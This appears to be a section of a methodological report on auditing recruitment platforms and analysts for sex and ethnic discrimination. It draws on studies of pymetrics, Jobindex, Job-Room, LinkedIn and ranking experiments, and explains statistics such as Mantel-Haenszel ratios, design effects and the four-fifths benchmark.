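The pooled figure of 0.47 in the first example is still useful because it shows that women were mostly considered for the crowded job, which may be unfair if the platform or the analysts put them there. A comparison within vacancies can't detect this, because it covers only what happens after someone has decided who is considered for which job, so an auditor needs both figures. Barcelona's ratio of 0.758 for full-time jobs could come from analysts' choices within vacancies, from women being considered for more crowded vacancies, or from both.

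### Position by position at pymetrics

Data from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games, show the effect of pooling. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and Bommasani and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as recommendations. The games include no questions about name, sex or race, and pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from each model.

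Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The company's researchers had earlier published averages across positions and found no gap that would prompt scrutiny under US standards. But an average can hide a low ratio in one position. If nine positions have a ratio of 0.95 and one has 0.60, the average is about 0.92.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that US guidelines assess discrimination job by job, so they tested each position separately. They flagged a position if a group's recommendation rate was less than 80% of the most-recommended group's rate and the difference was statistically significant. Then they applied a correction for running hundreds of tests.

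| | Recommended, all positions | Positions tested | Flagged before correction | Flagged after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to flagged positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

If Black and Asian applicants for the flagged positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-recommended group, 11,513 more Black applications and 29,320 more Asian applications would have advanced. Differences by sex were much smaller. Women were disadvantaged in 17 positions and men in one.

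The 10.6% refers to the 772 positions with enough data, not to all 1,746. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, and the test misses large gaps even in the positions they kept. Suppose 15 white and 15 Black applicants stated their race, and the model recommended nine of the white applicants. The difference would be significant only if the model recommended three or fewer of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.33 or less. If it recommended four, a ratio of 0.44, the test would not flag the position.

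About 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated total adverse impact. That is plausible for the number of positions and applications affected, but the percentage could be too high or too low, because nobody knows how common such gaps are in the positions they couldn't test.

The pooled figures probably looked acceptable because the many positions with small gaps diluted the large gaps in the others, though mild gaps in Black applicants' favour may have contributed. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) instead explains the figures with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, quotes Bana as saying that a similar example is "roughly the pattern we found". But if large opposite gaps had cancelled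 out, many positions should have disadvantaged white applicants, and only four did.

Stanford HAI also writes that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions where the system "discriminated" against them. The 26% is a share of Black applicants' applications, and the share of applicants is 30.7%. "Discriminated" is also stronger than the paper's finding. The paper shows adverse impact but does not claim that any employer broke the law.

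Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability or of how well the models predict performance, and they don't know whom the employers hired. They treat "not recommended" as a likely rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for people to read. Games may also behave differently from software that reads CVs. Many applicants live outside the United States, and London is the most common city in the data, so US guidelines may not apply to some of the flagged positions.

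The study also does not explain the gaps. Bana suspects that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, but she calls this a guess. Her co-author Dan Jurafsky told Stanford University (2026) that the team does not know what causes the disparities.

Pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily, and the agreement let it remove only confidential information from the paper. Its owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*. Marketplace could not reach pymetrics for *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds* (2026). Harver says in its *Summary of Bias Audit Results*, which covers an audit under New York City's rules, that candidates of different sexes and ethnic backgrounds have "nearly equal chances of advancing".

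### One ratio for many small vacancies

A public agency can't copy this method unchanged, because its vacancies are often too small to test one by one. If the analyst shortlists five people from ten women and ten men, the most even split possible is three to two, a ratio of 0.67, so every such vacancy would fall below the four-fifths benchmark for one sex or the other.

The Mantel-Haenszel method solves this by comparing women and men within each vacancy and then combining the comparisons. For each vacancy, the auditor needs four counts:

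- *a*, the women shortlisted
- *w*, the women considered
- *b*, the men shortlisted
- *m*, the men considered

With *N* as the total considered (*w* + *m*), the common ratio is:

sum of (*a* × *m* ÷ *N*) ÷ sum of (*b* × *w* ÷ *N*)

In the first example, the receptionist's job adds 8 × 40 ÷ 200 = 1.6 to the top sum and 2 × 160 ÷ 200 = 1.6 to the bottom one. The forklift job adds 2 × 40 ÷ 50 = 1.6 to the top and 8 × 10 ÷ 50 = 1.6 to the bottom. The common ratio is 3.2 ÷ 3.2 = 1, which correctly shows equal treatment, whereas the pooled ratio was 0.47. In the reversed version, where women did better in both jobs, the common ratio is 1.91.

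Pooling many small vacancies can reveal a gap that would not look unusual in any one of them. If 60 vacancies each had ten women and ten men, and analysts shortlisted two women and three men every time, the common ratio would be 0.67. A gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 times. The corresponding significance test treats the number of places in each vacancy as fixed, which suits shortlisting because giving one candidate a place leaves one fewer for the others. Vacancies where only one sex was considered add nothing to either sum.

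The Mantel-Haenszel ratio is still an average, so it is also 1 in the example where opposite disparities cancel out. An auditor should therefore calculate it separately for each type of job and check whether the results differ by more than chance would explain.

A regression with vacancy effects does a similar job. It gives each vacancy its own baseline shortlisting rate and estimates how far women and men depart from it. If sex is the only other variable, the regression adds little to Mantel-Haenszel. It is worthwhile when the auditor also wants to hold candidates' age and education constant, or to test whether the gap between women and men differs between full-time and part-time jobs.

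Vacancy effects also partly address Galdón-Clavell's argument that her records hold too few variables for a regression. Everyone considered for a vacancy faces the same sector, salary, hours and employer, so the effects account for these and for any other features of the vacancy, even those nobody recorded. They can't replace missing information about the candidates.

An ordinary logistic regression that estimates a separate effect for each of thousands of small vacancies tends to exaggerate the gap, so auditors should use conditional logistic regression, which avoids estimating those effects. Its result is an odds ratio, so they should not compare it with the 0.80 threshold for impact ratios. If analysts shortlist 40% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio is 0.80 but the odds ratio is 0.67.

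### Adjusting for education and experience

Suppose 100 women and 100 men are candidates for warehouse supervisor jobs, and 20 of the women and 60 of the men have five years' experience. Analysts shortlist 30% of the experienced candidates and 5% of the others, whatever their sex. They therefore shortlist 10 women and 20 men, so the ratio of the women's shortlisting rate to the men's is 0.50. Once the auditor adjusts for experience, the ratio is 1.

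If the job really takes five years' experience, the adjustment is right, because it removes a legitimate difference that the auditor might otherwise blame on bias. But if people with two years' experience do the job just as well, the adjustment hides an unfair requirement. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so a statistician can't tell from the records which one applies. Someone who knows warehouse work has to answer the question that Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, asks of any screening method: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

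Experience may also reflect earlier discrimination. If employers used to pass women over for supervisor jobs, women's CVs will show fewer years of supervisory experience. A ratio adjusted for experience then shows whether analysts added to this disadvantage, but not whether they passed it on.

Auditors should be especially careful with variables that the agency's staff create, such as TalentClue's field for the work they think a candidate could do. If staff underrate women when filling in that field, adjusting for it would hide the bias auditors are looking for.

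Adjustment can also reveal a gap. Suppose 60 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men hold a relevant diploma. Among those with the diploma, analysts shortlist 20% of the women and 30% of the men. Among those without it, they shortlist 5% of the women and 10% of the men. In total they shortlist 14 women and 14 men, so the overall ratio is 1, although women have a lower shortlisting rate than men in both groups.

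An audit should therefore report the unadjusted within-vacancy ratio first, then adjust for one variable at a time and explain why the job requires each one. Readers who reject a requirement can see how much of the gap it accounted for.

### Entries that share a candidate, a vacancy or an analyst

The usual significance tests assume that entries are independent. But a woman who comes up for thirty vacancies has the same CV each time, so thirty rejections may reflect one badly written profile. Galdón-Clavell uses chi-square tests, with Fisher's exact test for small samples, and describes no adjustment for related entries.

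The pymetrics data show that one person's results for different positions can be strongly linked. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. As a rough guide, if each rejection were independent and had the average probability of 41.8%, the figure would be about 3%. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with fewer than one in 5,000 under the same assumptions. Bommasani and colleagues' comparison, which allows for rejection rates that vary by position, also rules out independence. Part of the reason is that pymetrics reuses a person's game results for up to 330 days and used 42 of its models for positions at more than one employer.

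To see what would have happened if people had applied more widely, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants. The simulation produced results for 939 people, each of whom got at least 52 recommendations. But when it was limited to jobs that similar applicants had applied to, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

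Bommasani and colleagues suggest that this pattern may be specific to screening by a single vendor. In an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies, rejections matched what would be expected if the companies decided independently. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real candidates differ in ability, and analysts working separately would probably reject many of the same people.

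The design effect measures how much evidence the repetition costs:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of entries per candidate, and ρ (rho) measures how alike one candidate's outcomes are, from 0 (no more alike than outcomes from different candidates) to 1 (identical). With ten entries per candidate and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so 10,000 entries carry about as much information as 5,263 independent ones.

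Auditors have to divide a chi-square statistic by the design effect. A result of 6.0 has a p-value of 0.014 and looks significant. Dividing it by a design effect of 1.9 lowers it to 3.16 and raises the p-value to 0.076, above the usual 5% threshold, but does not change the impact ratio.

Barcelona's largest gaps would probably remain statistically significant after this correction. If the middle salary band held 100,000 entries, half of them women's, its chi-square statistic would be about 132. The design effect would have to exceed 12 to raise the p-value above 0.001, and 34 to raise it above 0.05. Results for small sectors or small groups are more likely to lose significance.

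However, a few candidates who appear very often can make the design effect much larger than it would be if everyone appeared equally often. Suppose 90 candidates have two entries each and ten have 82 each. The simple average is ten entries per candidate, but the formula uses an average that counts each candidate once per entry, which is 67.6. With the same ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 7.7 instead of 1.9.

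Correlation between entries for the same vacancy matters less once the auditor compares women and men within that vacancy, because a crowded vacancy lowers the chances of both. Correlation between entries handled by the same analyst is harder to deal with. If an agency has eight analysts and two of them favour men, the auditor can measure those eight people's habits very precisely from half a million entries. But the sample still includes only eight analysts, so it is a poor guide to how the next recruit will behave.

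An auditor with coded candidate numbers can avoid the formula by using a bootstrap. A computer draws a sample of candidates at random from the records, with repeats allowed, and keeps all of each person's entries together. It recalculates the ratio for each sample, and after a few thousand samples, the middle 95% of the ratios gives a plausible range. The auditor can resample vacancies or analysts in the same way. If the records don't show which entries belong to the same person, the auditor can at least report how large the design effect would have to be to overturn each finding.

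### Many tests, and tests that find nothing

An auditor who tests hundreds of vacancies or job types will flag some by chance. To correct for this, Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises with its rank. With five tests and a 5% limit, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05.

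Suppose the five p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. The first three are below their thresholds and remain significant. The fourth would pass an ordinary 5% test but is above its threshold of 0.04.

At pymetrics, the procedure reduced the number of positions flagged for Black applicants from 136 to 82, of which about four at most should be false alarms on average. The correction doesn't remove another weakness of the test, which is that it compares each group with whichever group did best at that position, and that group may have done best partly by luck. But this can't explain much of the result, since the same test flagged only 17 positions for white applicants before correction.

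Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for law enforcement, because a regulator might investigate only a few employers. Uncorrected results are likewise good enough for an agency choosing which vacancies to reread, but an auditor who publishes a list of sectors with unequal outcomes should correct the results first.

The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant difference as proof of equality. Suppose analysts shortlist 45 of 500 women and 60 of 500 men, a ratio of 0.75. The gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.12), but the plausible range for the ratio runs from 0.52 to 1.08, so women's chances of being shortlisted could be anywhere from about half of men's to slightly better than men's.

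To establish near-equality, the auditor has to decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable and then show that the whole plausible range for the gap lies within that limit. If analysts shortlist 10% of each sex, about 1,400 independent entries per sex are enough to rule out a ratio of shortlisting rates below 0.80. Ruling out a ratio below 0.90 takes about 6,200. An agency with too few entries for its chosen limit should report that it can't tell whether the rates are nearly equal.

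### The four-fifths benchmark as a screening rule

With very large numbers, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 240,000 entries for each sex and a shortlisting rate of around 10%, a ratio of 0.98 between the two sexes' rates would be significant, though few people would call that gap serious. An auditor therefore also needs a measure of how large the gap is, and the four-fifths benchmark is the most familiar one.

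Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that computer scientists have turned a rough guide for US regulators into a definition of discrimination. Disparate impact is the US counterpart of indirect discrimination. To establish it, a claimant must choose a suitable comparison population, show a significant difference and link it to a particular practice. The employer can then defend the practice as necessary for the business. A ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and courts give more weight to significance tests.

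Researchers also lost part of the original rule when they turned it into a formula. The guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest selection rate. A version widely used in computer science divides people into two groups and compares the minority with the majority, so it uses the wrong reference group if the majority has the lower selection rate. Women are the majority of Barcelona's pool, for example, so this version would use them as the reference group even if men had the higher selection rate.

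Software has spread the threshold further. Watkins and colleagues examined seven fairness tools and found that six suggested a threshold of 0.80. According to the documentation for one, Aequitas, any disparity between 0.8 and 1.25 "will be deemed fair". The documentation for pymetrics's own tool, Audit-AI, calls 0.80 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Watkins and colleagues warn that users may come to think of removing bias as adjusting the data until the ratio meets the threshold.

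The threshold also allows a larger gap in percentage points when selection rates are higher. If the best-placed group has a 10% chance of being shortlisted, another group can trail by up to two points and still pass. If the best-placed group has a 90% chance, the other can trail by up to 18 points. An agency could therefore improve its ratio by shortlisting more people of both sexes, even if the gap in percentage points stayed the same.

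The law behind the benchmark is now in dispute. Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking protection against disparate impact, and Bommasani and colleagues say it is unclear how a 2025 executive order will affect future policy. The dispute has no direct effect in Barcelona, where the threshold never had legal force.

These are good reasons not to use 0.80 as a pass mark, but it can still serve as a prompt to investigate. Watkins and colleagues criticise only the rule's validity in court and expressly leave aside how regulators use it. Galdón-Clavell cites a later version of their paper in support of using 0.80 as a prompt to investigate. The rule needs only four counts, and its threshold is fixed in advance, so nobody can choose a more convenient one after seeing the results.

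An agency should apply the benchmark to the within-vacancy ratio for a whole year or type of job, because single shortlists are too short, and publish the ratio with its plausible range. Staff should reread the vacancies and shortlists behind any ratio below 0.80, even if the numbers are too small for statistical significance. They should do the same for a ratio of 0.85 if its plausible range lies entirely below 1, because chance is then unlikely to explain why women are losing places.

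## Recruiter logs and controlled tests: separating the platform's part from the person's

Staff who reread the shortlists behind a low ratio need to know what to change. If few suitable women are registered, the agency has to reach more women. If searches miss women who are registered, analysts can change their keywords or ask the vendor to change the matching. If analysts pass over women whose profiles they have read, the agency needs clearer criteria. More than one of these explanations may apply in Barcelona, and Galdón-Clavell's records aren't enough to determine which.

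Recruitment platforms in Denmark and Switzerland log what recruiters see and whom they choose. In controlled tests, researchers chose the search or the order of the results themselves.

Records of each stage are useful because the impact ratios of successive stages multiply to give the overall ratio. Suppose a search returns suitable women at 0.70 times the rate for suitable men, and the analyst then shortlists the women on the screen at 1.10 times the rate for the men. The overall ratio is 0.70 × 1.10, or 0.77. An auditor who saw only the overall ratio might send the analyst for training, even though the analyst had narrowed the gap.

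### Whom Jobindex's recruiters saw and whom they contacted

Jobindex, the Danish job portal, fills vacancies in much the same way as Barcelona Activa. For each vacancy, a recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contacts 15 to 25 people. The search engine matches keywords and applies filters, without AI. Since 2023, a recommendation algorithm has also listed 100 candidates for the recruiter before the search begins. It compares the text of the advertisement with that of each CV, and Jobindex trained it on candidates' responses to earlier offers. Recruiters can work through the list or skip it.

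Kaya and Bogers analysed the logs for 58,765 jobs that recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. The logs record which CVs appeared on the recruiter's screen, which the recruiter opened and whom the recruiter contacted. For each step, they calculated an impact ratio by dividing the share of all women in the online CV database who got that far by the same share for men.

| Women's ratio to men | Recommendations skipped (21,695 jobs) | Recommendations used (37,070 jobs) |
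|---|---|---|
| Appeared on screen | 0.687 | 0.734 |
| Opened | 0.693 | 0.783 |
| Contacted | 0.813 | 0.854 |

If Jobindex had automatically contacted the algorithm's top candidates, in the same numbers as its recruiters did, the ratio would have been 0.699.

Dividing the ratio for contacts by the ratio for appearing on screen gives the recruiters' own contribution, which is 1.18 for jobs where they skipped the recommendations and 1.16 where they used them. Recruiters therefore contacted the women they saw at a higher rate than the men they saw, and the shortage of women was already present in the profiles they were shown.

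Kaya and Bogers conclude that closer scrutiny leads to fairer choices, and suggest that recruiters may be aiming for diversity, perhaps without realising it. But the results list hides names, photos, birth dates and gender, so recruiters would have had to guess which candidates were women. A more mundane explanation is that keyword searches return many poor matches, most of them men. Rejecting them would raise women's share without anyone thinking about gender.

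The platform isn't responsible for the whole of the 0.687 either. Which profiles appear depends on the recruiter's keywords and filters, how far the recruiter scrolls and which jobs employers advertise. If Jobindex handles more vacancies for electricians than for medical secretaries, even an unbiased recruiter with a perfect search tool will contact more men. The study starts with everyone who has a CV online, whether or not they could do the job.

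Comparing people within the same job category removes part of this problem. Women's ratio for contacts was 0.59 among electricians and 2.43 among medical secretaries. In childcare, where 64% of the CVs are women's, the ratio was 0.73. Men did better in about 85% of the 87 categories, so the mix of vacancies can't be the only cause. But a category still contains many different jobs, and the study doesn't compare equally qualified candidates.

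The study's claim that recruiters and the algorithm together are "more than the sum of" their parts is based on a ratio for contacts of 0.854 with the recommendations and 0.813 without. But recruiters decided for each job whether to look at the recommendations, often based on its sector and how difficult it seemed, so the two groups of jobs may have differed from the start.

The algorithm's own lists suggest that the jobs where recruiters used its recommendations differed from the jobs where they didn't. Jobindex generated 100 recommendations for every job, whether or not the recruiter used them. Women's ratio in these lists was 0.659 for the jobs where recruiters used them and 0.642 for all jobs, so it must have been about 0.61 for the rest. Because the same algorithm produced all the lists and no recruiter had changed them, the difference of about 0.05 must come from the jobs. It is as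 large as the difference in contacts attributed in the paper to combining human and machine.

The reported significance test doesn't settle whether the recommendations help. Kaya and Bogers give the difference in contacts as 0.063, but 0.854 minus 0.813 is 0.041. The larger figure matches 0.876 minus 0.813, where 0.876 counts only the candidates whom recruiters found by searching after they had looked at the recommendations. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, had access to the data, but Bogers did not. Jobindex could test whether the recommendations help by hiding them for a randomly chosen half of its jobs.

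Women's ratio among the algorithm's top recommendations rose by about 0.002 a month during the study, although nobody retrained the algorithm. The increase must therefore have come from the CVs or the vacancies. It can't simply reflect more women joining, because the ratio already accounts for the number of women in the database. An agency can run a similar check by repeating a fixed set of searches every month on an unchanged version of the platform. Any change in the ratio then comes from the pool rather than the analysts. In Barcelona, this check might have shown whether a changing pool helped to narrow the gap between 2017 and 2022.

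### Comparing candidates in the same search in Switzerland

Job-Room is the recruitment platform of the Swiss public employment service. Recruiters search its database of job seekers directly, without an agency analyst. Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler tracked these recruiters in a study published in *Nature* in 2021. The data cover more than 450,000 searches between March and December 2017, according to *How recruiters discriminate on employment websites*, a release from the Swiss National Science Foundation, which funded the study. The searches returned 16.9 million profiles, and recruiters opened 3.4 million of them. Recruiters have to click a button to get a candidate's full contact details, and the study used that click as its outcome.

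The researchers compared job seekers with otherwise identical characteristics. Swissinfo's *Foreigners face discrimination in online recruitment, study confirms* reports that they used machine learning to control for all the relevant characteristics that recruiters could see. The Barcelona audit could not do this because it had no data on experience and skills. Recruiters on Job-Room can choose whom to contact based only on what the profile shows, and the researchers had the same information, so qualifications missing from the profile can't explain the recruiters' choices.

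*Adapting to Scarcity* (Klaeui, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the same platform and explains how to compare candidates within a search. Its regression gives each search its own baseline, so it compares only people whom the same recruiter saw during the same search. An auditor can likewise give each vacancy its own baseline.

The logs also let researchers compare how the same candidate fares in different searches, because most job seekers are willing to work in several occupations and appear in searches for each. Recruiters were 27% less likely to contact people who had last worked in a different occupation. When Klaeui and colleagues adjusted for qualifications and each candidate's average chance of being contacted, the gap fell to 7%. About three-quarters of the original gap therefore reflected differences between the candidates.

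A candidate baseline can show whether the same women do worse, relative to the same men, when the job is full-time, though it can't measure the penalty for being a woman, because a candidate's sex is the same in every search. In Barcelona, analysts shortlisted women less often than men for full-time jobs but not for part-time ones. The women considered for the two kinds of job may have been different people, so an auditor with coded candidate numbers could repeat the comparison using only people who came up for both. If the difference remained, it would be much harder to explain by the women's qualifications.

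On Job-Room, recruiters were on average 6.5% less likely to contact immigrants than Swiss job seekers with otherwise identical characteristics. The penalty was largest for people from the Balkans, Africa, the Middle East and Asia. It ranged from 4% to 19% across immigrant and minority groups, according to Kaya and Bogers' summary of the study. LSE's *Big data from online recruitment platforms show discrimination* (2021) adds that long work experience did not make up for it. A 19% penalty gives an impact ratio of 0.81, so even the worst-affected group would pass the four-fifths benchmark.

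Gender made no difference on average, but its effect varied by occupation. Recruiters were 7% less likely to contact women than men in the five occupations with the smallest share of women, and 13% more likely in the five with the largest. Hangartner and colleagues estimate a 50% penalty for women among skilled forestry, fishery and hunting workers. These results resemble Barcelona's, where women's share of the shortlist fell in architecture and rose in healthcare. Because the Swiss comparison controls for experience and skills, it makes stereotyping a more plausible explanation in Barcelona too, though it can't prove that stereotyping was the cause there.

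The time of day provides further evidence that part of the penalty for immigrants comes from the recruiters themselves. The penalty grew towards noon and in the evening, when recruiters spent less time on each profile. Job-Room shows the same fields all day, so its layout can't explain the change. Hangartner and colleagues suggest that unconscious stereotypes have more influence when people are tired or want to go home. An agency that already logs when analysts open profiles could use those logs to run the same check.

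This method covers only the people a search returned, so the study would not have detected it if Job-Room's search had left out half the suitable immigrants. SNSF explains that the "typically" foreign group had a foreign-sounding name, a foreign nationality and a language of their country of origin. The recruiter saw all three together, so the penalty can't be traced to any one of them. The study also measured clicks on the contact button, which don't always lead to interviews.

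Profiles on Job-Room also contain details that Barcelona's records lack, such as the hours a candidate wants to work. In an analysis of the same data that Klaeui and colleagues cite, Kopp found that recruiters penalise men who say they want to work part-time. Without this information, nobody can check whether analysts in Barcelona reacted to such statements.

### Searching LinkedIn without a recruiter

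An auditor without logs can still test a platform by searching it. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, did this without LinkedIn's permission, using a basic recruiter subscription that costs $170 a month. They ran 78 different searches and collected data on about 26,000 candidates. For 40 of the searches, they typed a job title, such as "civil engineer" or "paralegal", and saved the first 200 results in the New York area. The other 38 combined job titles and skills, mostly taken from real advertisements, and were narrow enough that they could save every result. They repeated many of the searches on five consecutive days.

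No recruiter chose anyone in this test. The program that collected the results also avoided opening profiles, because LinkedIn adjusts its rankings to what a user clicks on. Any imbalance in the order of the results therefore came from how the platform handled the search, not from someone's judgement of the candidates.

Behzad and colleagues inferred gender from first names, and their labels matched hand-checked ones 95% of the time. They also tried to infer race from names, but those labels matched only 72% of the time, even with just two groups, white and other. The results for gender are therefore much more reliable.

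In 2019, LinkedIn described a method for balancing its search results. If women make up 30% of the people a search returns, they should make up about 30% of the top 10, the top 50 and so on. Behzad and colleagues found that women fell short of their expected share in the top 25 of nearly every narrow search. By about the 75th place, most of the gap had disappeared. This pattern fits a balancing method that works less well at the top, where recruiters look first.

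They measured the shortfall by dividing each gender's share of the top results by its share of the full list and taking the lower of the two figures, on a logarithmic scale. Across all usable searches, the worse-off gender had on average about 70% of its expected share of the top 25 and 81% of its expected share of the top 100, compared with the 99% LinkedIn had reported for the top 100.

Part of the difference from LinkedIn's figure is probably noise. The measure uses the worse-off gender's result, so its average falls below 100% unless every list is perfectly balanced. Wrong gender labels lower it further. If women are 30% of the list, the top 25 should contain seven or eight of them, so mislabelling one lowers their apparent share by about 13%. But random errors should lower men's share about as often as women's, so they can't easily explain why women were underrepresented at the top of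 nearly every narrow search.

When the searches were repeated on later days, women who had appeared in the top 25 or top 50 on the first day were about seven percentage points more likely than men to have dropped out of that group. Candidates who drop out have less chance of being seen. Behzad and colleagues couldn't tell whether people dropped out because they had found a job or because LinkedIn had reordered its results.

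The test covers the order of the results but not who is missing from them, because it bases women's expected share on the list that LinkedIn returned. If the search had returned only 20 of 60 suitable women but spread them evenly through the list, the test would have found nothing wrong. The test also doesn't measure suitability, so the men at the top may have been better matches or more likely to reply, which LinkedIn's score takes into account.

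The researchers wanted to create fictional profiles that differed in only one respect, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks stopped them. They ask LinkedIn to let researchers create test accounts that real recruiters can't see.

### Changing the order of the list

A low place on the list matters only if people choose from the top. *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, December 2025), a study from the FINDHR project, tests whether they do. In it, 142 online workers in Europe shortlisted fictional candidates for ten jobs, picking one or three from each list of 10 or 20. Half the participants read that an AI had selected the list, which made no measurable difference.

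Some candidates had names typical of European countries and others had names typical of countries such as Morocco, India or Nigeria. The researchers designed the two groups to be equally suitable and showed them in three kinds of order.

| Order of the list | European candidates' advantage in shortlisting | Approximate impact ratio for non-Europeans |
|---|---|---|
| By suitability | 12% | 0.88 |
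| Europeans mostly first | 22% | 0.78 |
| Non-Europeans mostly first | 1% | 0.99 |

The last two orders are mirror images, so if participants had responded only to a candidate's place on the list, non-Europeans should have led by as much when listed first as Europeans did when listed first. But putting non-Europeans first only brought them level. Averaging the two results, 22% and 1%, cancels the effect of order and leaves Europeans with an advantage of roughly 11.5%. Order moved the result by about 10.5 points in either direction, so in this experiment the order of the list and the content of the profiles mattered about equally.

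The remaining difference appeared only when candidates had foreign schools and employers as well as non-European names. Participants shortlisted 12% of these candidates, compared with 17% of candidates with European names and 18% of those with non-European names but European schools and employers. The researchers had also written the profiles with foreign schools and employers using less common terms for the same jobs and degrees. Independent raters who couldn't see names or organisations scored these profiles slightly lower too, so the wording probably accounts for some of the difference. Unusual wording can therefore keep the platform from finding a profile and also make the analyst less likely to shortlist it.

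The effect of order depended on the task. When candidates differed widely in suitability, 18% of choices came from the bottom half of the list, compared with 31% when candidates were similarly suitable. Participants also looked further down the list if they could read full profiles without clicking. In the settings where people relied most on the order, Europeans' advantage was 41% when they were listed first and 2% when they were listed last. Where people relied on it least, the figures were 4% and zero. An agency can therefore reduce the harm done by a skewed ranking without changing the ranking, by showing full profiles and asking for longer shortlists.

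The experiment supports Fabris and colleagues' conclusion that equal visibility doesn't guarantee equal shortlisting. It is less certain that the effects would be the same size in real recruitment, because most participants were not recruiters, none had anything to lose from a bad choice, the profiles were simple, and the two unequal orders were more extreme than a real platform would use. The study varied ethnicity and did not test for gender discrimination.

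The researchers watched 12 people with recruitment experience do a shorter version of the task. Most read the list from the top down. Many assumed it was sorted by years of experience or the number of matching skills, but it was sorted by a combined suitability score. Someone who believes a list runs from most to least experienced may stop reading too early. An agency can prevent that by telling its analysts how the platform sorts candidates.

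### Tests an agency could run

Unlike most of these researchers, an agency employs the people who search and can ask the vendor for a test copy of the platform. It can then change one thing at a time.

| Test | Cause it isolates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat saved searches with one attribute of a profile changed | The platform's response to that attribute | The analyst's choices, and the other ways in which women's and men's real profiles differ |
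| Repeat saved searches without one filter | The filter's effect on who comes up | Whether the job justifies the filter, and whether an analyst would have shortlisted the people it removed |
| Show results in random order | The effect of a candidate's place on the list | Everyone the search did not return |
| Give one vacancy to two analysts | Differences between individual analysts | Habits that all the analysts share, and the platform's matching |

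None of these tests explains who registered with the agency in the first place, which still takes a comparison with an outside count.

Suppose the agency uses 200 saved searches to test whether a candidate's sex affects the results. For each search, it writes two versions of a fictional profile that fits the vacancy, one for a woman and one for a man. It adds the versions to the test copy one at a time, in case the platform treats them as duplicates, and runs the search each time. In 164 cases, the platform returns both versions or neither. In 30 cases it returns only the man's, and in 6 only the woman's. If sex made no difference, those 36 cases should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

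The agency should first run each search twice with an identical profile. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation of the recruitment platforms Manatal and Talenteria, found that both gave different scores to identical CVs. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. On such a platform, a single difference between a man's profile and a woman's doesn't establish bias. The identical pairs show how many differences to expect from the software's inconsistency alone, which should be none for a plain keyword search.

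Changing only the field for sex may reveal little, because many platforms don't use that field to match people. The agency can learn more by changing a detail that often differs between men and women, for example by using a feminine job title or adding a two-year career break. It should test these changes separately so it can tell which one affected the results.

The agency can also keep the profiles fixed and change the query. In the earlier warehouse supervisor example, the search for *encargado* returned 20 of 60 suitable women because the platform matched exact words. Suppose that adding *encargada* to the query raises the number to 55, that switching the platform to near matches does the same, and that doing both still gives 55. Either change closes nearly the whole gap, so the blame can't be split into percentages for the platform and the analyst. The gap arose because the analyst typed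 only one form and the platform didn't recognise the other. The agency can choose the cheaper remedy, which is probably to have analysts type both words until the vendor adds a synonym list.

To measure a filter's effect, the agency should run the search with and without it on the same copy of the database, so that people joining or leaving between runs don't distort the result. Because filters can exclude the same people, the agency should remove each one separately and then remove them together. Suppose an age limit excludes 30 people and a filter for recent graduates excludes 32, and 28 people are excluded by both. Removing only the age limit brings back two people, which makes it look harmless, but removing both filters brings back 34.

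This replay shows who would have come up, but analysts might still have passed over them. To find out, the agency can switch off the age filter for a random half of new vacancies and compare the shortlists. If the shortlisted candidates are just as young without it, analysts may be choosing by the ages they see on screen, or the older candidates may lack something the job needs.

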